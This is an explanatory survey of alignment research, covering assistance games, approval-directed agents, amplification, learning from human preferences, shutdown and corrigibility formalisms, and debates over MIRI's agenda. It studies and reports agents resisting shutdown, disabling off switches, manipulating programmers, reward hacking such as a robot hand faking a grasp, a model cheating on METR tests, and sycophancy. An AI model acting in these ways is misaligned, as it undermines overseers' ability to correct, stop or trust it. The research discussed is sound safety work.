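A more basic difficulty is that the robot in the game wants the person's reward to be high because the definition says so. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports that MIRI's first objection to these games, now often known as assistance games, is that nobody knows how to build one at all. A neural network that learns by trial and error might end up with a different objective, like the mesa-optimizers that Demski and Garrabrant worried about. CIRL is useful as a description of what a helpful machine would do, but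 it does not include a training method that reliably produces one. (The Berkeley group also used a related game to study whether a robot would let people switch it off, which the next section covers.)

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Christiano published his proposals between late 2014 and 2017 in online essays on what he called AI control. *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and his human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

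An agent that maximises reward over time might deceive Hugh today to get better ratings tomorrow. Arthur considers only the rating of his next action, and Hugh would rate the deception badly if he thought it over. Mistakes should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will do lazy work and Hugh will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

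The disadvantage is that Arthur only takes actions that look good to both him and Hugh. In a game of chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may lose to a better player. Christiano replies that Hugh does not actually have to rate the actions, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, use powerful computers and assistants, and judge small steps, such as which line of play to examine next.

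Hugh's ratings should reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to waiting and −100 to a collapse, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so Arthur waits.

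Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without giving it internal goals. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and the part of him that predicts them might pursue its own goals. Christiano suggested that Hugh's approval could guide those internal steps too, but admitted this might not be realistic.

### Is a roughly right model enough?

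In another essay on Arbital, Christiano used the term "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents, agents that imitate their user, and agents that learn the user's short-term preferences. He argued that all three tolerate error. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that killing its user is something the user would not approve of, do or want. He thought that even a model that is only roughly right would lead the agent to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would give people time to correct its other mistakes. He compared the right behaviour to the centre of a huge crater, which an agent will reach from wherever it lands inside.

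MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. According to Christiano's summary in a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky expected a system to learn a general rule such as "people approve of actions that maximise expected utility", combined with a slightly wrong idea of utility. The system might then predict approval for an action that kills the user, because that action scores highest under the wrong idea. Christiano was not persuaded, since any person would find this prediction comically bad. He thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

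Ryan Carey commented on the same page that Christiano's argument works if the agent picks from the kinds of action people normally take, as a quantilizer does, but works much less well if the agent searches for the highest predicted approval. Suppose a model badly misjudges one action in a million. An agent that picks typical actions will rarely encounter such an error, but one that searches a billion actions will find about a thousand, and the worst may have the highest predicted rating. So even if the crater is as wide as Christiano thought, a powerful search can still find a way out of it.

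### Building a stronger overseer

Act-based agents have no more foresight than their users, so Christiano needed a way for people to keep up with their machines. His plan, which he called iterated distillation and amplification, builds each new overseer from many calls to a weaker system:

1. Start with a weak system that people trust.
2. Give a person many copies of it. The person splits a hard question into parts, hands them out and combines the answers.
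3. Train a new, faster system to do what the person and the copies did together.
4. Replace the copies with the new system and repeat.

If the person makes 10 calls each round and training loses no capability, then after three rounds one call to the newest system does the work of 1,000 calls to the original. The overseer is supposed to be more capable than the system in training at every stage, because it has many copies of the previous system to help.

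In a critique that MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky doubted that a system made of aligned parts would itself be aligned. He imagined a huge bureaucracy of agents who each live for one day, are bright enough to learn algebra in that time, and pass messages to one another. He asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. If they succeeded by following instructions that none of them understood, their good intentions wouldn't affect the result, because none of them could tell whether the method served a good or bad purpose.

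Christiano answered that he thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds, rather than rely on good parts adding up to a good whole. He agreed that the plan fails if the combined system can only become capable through such optimisation. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can split intellectual work into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

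Yudkowsky also asked what would happen when the new system copied its overseer imperfectly. If people ask for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily test whether it does, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior, which Yudkowsky considered a valuable insight. But he thought exact imitation would take an AI smarter than any human, which would already be dangerous. An imitation that only fools a human judge could contain anything the judge can't detect.

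Christiano accepted that exact imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to inspect the weaker system's reasoning, which is the informed oversight problem in MIRI's second agenda. He also wanted separate methods for preventing rare but terrible mistakes. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

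Language models have since weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. They could imitate human writing well enough for a lot of work long before anyone would have called them superintelligent. His worry about hidden extras still applies, because the imitation is inexact and nobody can fully inspect it. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the plan was incomplete, but Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as "messy", and adds that nobody has made them precise.

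### The human-preferences experiment of 2017

An experiment could test a simpler part of the programme, which was whether a person's judgements could replace a written reward. In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind reported that they could. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not let their agents see any score. A person watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The person could also call the clips equal or say that they weren't comparable. Three processes ran at the same time:

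1. The agent practised, using ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise a predicted reward.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and showed them to the person. It favoured pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.
3. The reward model, a neural network, adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices the person had made so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to r₁ for one clip and r₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

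P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Sums of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference matters, as with chess players' Elo ratings. The model's penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person chooses the second. Training changes the rewards to reduce this penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps a few careless clicks from distorting the model.

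This resembles the semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, except that the person supplies comparisons instead of occasional rewards. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also described their method as a special case of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

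Contractors, who had one or two sentences of instructions per task, made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks. The researchers judged the last three tasks in this table themselves:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Varied widely from game to game |
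| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm. This was because an agent trying random moves rarely passes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

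A person typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 of labour. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, or about 0.1% according to the abstract of the conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip than under an hour of feedback did.

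The experiment also produced new kinds of reward hacking. In one test, a program replaced the person and compared clips by their true score, but only at the beginning, before the agent had learned much. The reward model then stayed fixed, and in *Pong* it captured only part of the game. Agents trained with it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. New comparisons during training help because they cover any strange behaviour the agent has started to show.

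Fresh feedback doesn't help if the person giving it is mistaken. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The fix depended on somebody noticing the problem and knowing what information the evaluators lacked. It worked for this task because people can recognize a grasp when they can see it properly.

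### Language models and oversight today

OpenAI later applied the method to language. A person compares two answers to the same request instead of two clips. A reward model learns from those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021).

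This is much less than Christiano had planned. The person judges a finished answer, often without help from other systems, and the reward reflects what people like at the time, which may not be what they would approve of after days of thought. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many people recognised the flattery, but users' quick ratings still rewarded it.

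It is harder to oversee work whose faults people can't recognise at all. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, sets a goal for what it calls amplified oversight: feedback as close as possible to what a person would give with unlimited time and a full understanding of the system's reasons for its answer. That person is nearly the same as the imagined Hugh in Christiano's essay, and ten years later such feedback is still a goal. Other AI systems can help a person check an answer, but the person then has to know whether to trust those systems.

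Automatic tests can replace human judgement for some work, such as programming, but only if passing the test means doing the job. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, passing tests without doing the work they were meant to check, though METR could examine the attempts and identify some of the cheating. The robot hand's evaluators couldn't tell that it was only appearing to grasp the object until someone drew white lines to help them judge depth. For many tasks, nobody knows what would similarly help evaluators spot a failure.

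In Christiano's example of such a task, a system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can trust the system and approve the design, or they can reject every plan they don't understand and give up whatever those plans would have achieved. Amplification was meant to avoid that choice by splitting the argument into steps that people could check, but it is still unclear how much difficult work can be split this way.

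## The shutdown problem in three formulations

As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. If its designers make shutdown attractive, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that does neither. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and Berkeley each stated the problem mathematically, with different assumptions about what the agent knows and whether its goal is right.

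### Corrigibility and utility indifference

MIRI announced its version in October 2014. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, write that a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, should at least

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers,
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault, and
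- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

"Corrigibility" rejects two obvious solutions. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In the paper's example, an agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them, and its programmers assume they can complain if it alarms them. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

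Another approach is to penalise deception, but this gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They instead wanted an agent with no reason to resist shutdown.

To make progress, they studied a single form of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent

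1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no reason to prevent a press,
3. has no reason to cause one,
4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses the normal function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 1, and the chance of a press is 1/2. An agent that leaves the button alone expects (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and one that blocks the button gets 10. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 20, the agent does best by causing a press:

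| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 1, plus a correction of 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do something harmful on purpose, so that its programmers press it.

The last row uses a method called utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had introduced it with the example of a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. The threat only gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction after a press, equal to

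the expected value of normal operation if nobody presses − the expected value of shutdown if somebody does.

Here the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. It depends on the agent's first action. If that action raises the value of normal operation to 50, the correction rises to 49. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down after a press, because the correction adds the same amount to all its remaining options and so doesn't change which is best.

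The agent still has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that a shutdown in which they keep running is worth −100. If the agent does the extra work, normal operation is worth 9.99, and the correction raises shutdown to 9.99 too. If it doesn't, normal operation is worth 10, and a correction of 110 raises shutdown from −100 to 10. The agent therefore skips the extra work and builds machines that don't obey the button. It would do this however small the gain and however bad the result, which violates the fourth requirement.

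The method also gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so normal operation is worth 10 when the button is not pressed. The correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

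Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals, one of the problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda, might prevent this second failure. The first looked harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They also had no definition of a safe shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, but if it had to take the building down first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days. They concluded that even this small part of corrigibility was "wide-open".

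### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had also co-written the corrigibility paper, asked what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it. They assumed that the reward was correct and that the interruptions were the problem.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

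Orseau and Armstrong begin by modeling an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's rule for choosing actions, rather than as an event in its environment, like rain. The operator replaces that rule with another, such as "stop moving". They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards

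r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, a′ is the action in s′ with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

If γ is ignored for simplicity, Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to the position of having just gone outside, because carrying a box is the best next action even on days when the operator forces the robot to stop. Sarsa averages the actual outcomes, 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and gets 0.5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays in and sorts boxes for 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing a′ from the robot's own rule after an interruption, instead of using the action the operator imposed. DeepMind's off-switch gridworld later showed a similar difference between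 algorithms.

The proofs for these algorithms require that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover permanent shutdown or a robot that breaks. The agent also has to keep exploring, which it can't do if every button press works. A press therefore takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic, computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. For this agent, the probability that a press of the button works at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps.

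MIRI called the paper "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility. The paper shows that resistance to interruption can come from the learning rule, and that a designer can then remove it without changing the reward. But the method makes the agent ignore interruptions, which isn't always desirable. If an operator switches a robot off at two every morning, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong thought such cases might need a completely different solution. They also didn't know whether their approach would extend to every kind of learning algorithm.

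### The off-switch game

The Berkeley researchers who developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot learns a person's reward, wanted to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a robot aims to get the best result for a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot can take the action it is considering at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

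Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better by 4 because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For this to hold, the robot has to treat her decision as information. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, for example because of lightning, deferring would be worth 1 (half of 2), and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

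People do make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4 the value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot bypasses her. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, the limit is e = 0.05. In this example, a robot that favours acting defers only while the human's chance of error is lower than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

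In their own model, errors do less harm because people mostly make them when little is at stake. The probability that the human approves an action worth U to her is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she approves an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth 1 about 55% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions behind this model typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

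An overconfident robot is hard to correct, so a designer might try to make the robot safer by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot defer more but also makes it less useful, because it is less able to tell which action to propose. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Carey's objection: a mistake in the code

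The theorem requires the robot to have accurate beliefs about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper supported by MIRI, examines what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 to the human in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and a safe plan is always worth 1. A sign error turns the −50 into +54 in one robot in ten.

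The faulty robot calculates that the risky plan is worth at least 2 whatever she wants, so nothing she does can change its decision, and it carries on when she tells it to shut down. She loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain from the rest. The robot is still uncertain about what she wants, but it doesn't account for the possibility that its code is wrong.

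Carey then has the robot obey a fixed shutdown command that its reasoning can't override. The human can now ask for the safe plan and stop any robot that starts the risky one. The human gets 1 from each of the nine good robots and 0 from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can press the button, it takes that route and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes the good robots shut down too. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's utility and fails if it slightly raises it, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

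People need an off switch most when other precautions have failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on those precautions. Carey recommends a shutdown module small and simple enough to verify, and a robot with a slight incentive to keep that module even if much of its other code is wrong. Carey concludes that such a system seems feasible within the Berkeley framework, but doesn't construct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

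### Yudkowsky's objection: fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the robot will defer only as long as it has something to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. The AI now thinks that either of two other goals could be right.

Suppose the AI would achieve 100 if it pursued the right goal and 0 if it pursued the wrong one, and people would achieve 60 without it. If the AI had to guess the goal, it would average 50, so it would let people shut it down. But it could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for the full 100. An AI therefore has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects to learn the right goal later.

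Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They warned that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

It doesn't help to make the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. If people's behaviour contains no information about the right goal, the AI has no reason to think they would pursue it well after a shutdown, and so no reason to defer to them.

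If the AI would eventually learn what people really want, this might not matter. Defenders of the Berkeley approach compare such an AI to a good parent, who doesn't obey everything an angry toddler demands. They argue that the real difficulty is giving the AI a set of possible goals that includes the right one, which is a problem for any method of learning values. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI guaranteed to learn the right goal would need no off switch. But he worries that nobody knows how to specify such an AI, and that an AI that will settle on a wrong goal has the same reasons to resist shutdown as one that started with that goal.

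Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and willing to learn more, but that gives it no reason to reconsider the paperclips. Berkeley's defenders are right in their reply about where the difficulty lies, but they concede that uncertainty can't replace an off switch that works even when the designers have chosen the wrong set of possible goals.

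### What the three approaches assume and prove

| | Utility indifference | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's goal** | Fixed and possibly wrong | Fixed and correct | The human's, which the agent has to learn |
| **Main assumption** | Programmers can define a safe shutdown | The agent can recover from any situation and keeps exploring | The agent's beliefs are accurate and the human rarely errs |
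| **Result** | The agent obeys the button and won't pay to change the chance of a press | Interruptions don't bias what the agent learns in the long run | The agent prefers to leave the switch working |
| **Left out** | A reason to keep the button working | Wrong rewards and permanent shutdown | Faulty code and other sources of information |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard Orseau and Armstrong's result as complementary to their own, since it concerns how interruptions affect learning, while theirs concerns what an agent with given beliefs should do. They disagree more deeply with MIRI, where Soares and colleagues looked for a shutdown button that works even when the agent's goal is wrong, and didn't find one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot can have a positive reason to accept shutdown, but only by assuming that it is already trying to serve the human and considers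 the right possibilities.

### Theoretical work since 2024

Recent theorists have revised the requirements as well as the solutions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

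Others go further and make shutdown the agent's aim. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that such an agent would press its off button if it could reach it, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown instead of harm. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to stop AI agents, Vincent Conitzer makes a similar proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). The danger, which Soares and colleagues identified, is that an agent that can't reach the button will manipulate or threaten people until they press it. Goldstein considers this less serious than they did.

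In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown problem as a special case of the Berkeley group's assistance game. They question whether ordinary utilities can express the requirement that an agent obey a stop command. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000, an agent will disobey for a task worth 1,001, and any other finite penalty has the same weakness. They therefore rank obedience above every other objective, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it.

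This closes the gap in the arithmetic but has its own risks. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *The Law of Stop* adds that giving the stop command absolute priority works only if everything around the agent can cope with a sudden stop, which is the same problem as with the half-finished building.

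Work on the Berkeley game has focused on what the human knows and how much the robot can learn from her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see everything. A human who can't see the robot's evidence may make more mistakes, and in the original game a robot defers less to someone who makes more mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person's action may not reveal her goal. Suppose a robot considers two goals equally likely. Turning left is the only best action under her true goal, but left and right are equally good under the other goal. If she turns left, the robot's confidence in the true goal rises only to 2/3. The paper proposes that she choose actions that teach the robot her goal, and that the robot interpret them that way.

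Paul Christiano suggested that training might produce corrigibility without a complete theory of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, calls it plausible that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would make corrigibility stable. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), reports that some leading language models resisted shutdown in tests when they had unfinished tasks.

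*The Law of Stop* concludes from the theoretical results that regulators shouldn't rely on an agent's cooperation. It recommends permissions that limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it, and external controls that work whether or not it cooperates. Carey's verified module rests on similar reasoning, but Carey also wanted the agent to have no incentive to remove it. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to depend on restraints alone, because an agent more intelligent than its makers might find a way around controls that looked secure to them.

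## The dispute over agent foundations, 2016 to 2017

The argument over MIRI's research began before any of the agendas appeared. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, later the executive director of Open Philanthropy, called a meeting with MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky admitting that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. Three years later, when Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, it made a serious effort to understand MIRI's work and the reasons for it.

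### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. All five were in "highly reliable agent design", its name for the part of the 2014 agenda on world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. One, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that reasons reliably about computations like its own. The other four were about logical uncertainty: a draft by Vadim Kosoy, two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and the still unpublished result on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

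Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers and one or two outside academics read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who had all just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

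Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although the reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

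The advisers had a rival agenda, which may have influenced their view of what was relevant. But the outside academics had no such stake and were not impressed either. Christiano, who had the most developed alternative to MIRI's approach, also tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy's own assessment might be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to support something so unusual. It also thought that MIRI's pessimism about standard methods added a useful point of view, and that MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might go better. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when almost nobody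 else was, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable, but objected that two papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later explained that one paper formalised the ability to learn theorems while respecting the logical relations between claims, and the other formalised the ability to notice that claims of a certain kind usually turn out to be true. The obvious method for each ability ruled out the other, and logical induction came from noticing this conflict and finding a way to have both. One of the proofs had taken less than a week. Soares thought the reviewers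 had judged the papers by how hard the proofs were, when the difficult part was working out what to prove.

### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares had already defended this kind of work in *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), which selects problems by asking what people still could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

MIRI chose to work on problems that researchers would not know how to solve even with vast computing power. One example is the diamond goal in the 2014 agenda. Even a computer the size of Jupiter would not be enough to achieve it, because ontology identification is unsolved. By contrast, researchers know how to solve computer vision in principle and only need a practical method. If an indestructible box showed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, a program that works like AIXI could learn to answer well with unlimited computing power.

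Soares pointed to the earlier successes of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before anyone had a modern computer, and of Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a formal foundation after centuries of paradoxes. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but an engineer who knows the theory can check whether a program assigns a starting probability of zero to some possibility, in which case the program can never learn from evidence that the possibility is true.

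Soares lists only successes, so these precedents show that theory can come decades before the technology, but not how often it does. A fair count would include formal theories that later engineers never needed. *MIRI's Approach* itself calls it a "controversial claim" that work on problems chosen this way will help with AI systems of any architecture.

In 2017 Yudkowsky added an argument from computer security. An ordinary careful engineer imagines a thief stealing the password file, and encrypts it. An engineer with what Yudkowsky called "security mindset" has the computer store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are enough to check a login. The encrypted file is safe only if the key stays secret, an assumption the second design avoids because it has no key. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way, instead of adding a defence for each failure they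 could imagine. This helps explain why MIRI gave little weight to remedies that had only passed a test. However, security engineers learned this habit from decades of attacks on real systems, and in 2017 nobody had comparable experience with advanced AI.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He wrote that he had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of its reasons, so he reconstructed the case himself:

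1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore start by finding such a description, since a catastrophe is likely without one.

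He agreed with much of this. He thought existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave, and he accepted that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they had some description of what it was doing that gave them confidence in it. However, he doubted whether MIRI's research would supply that description.

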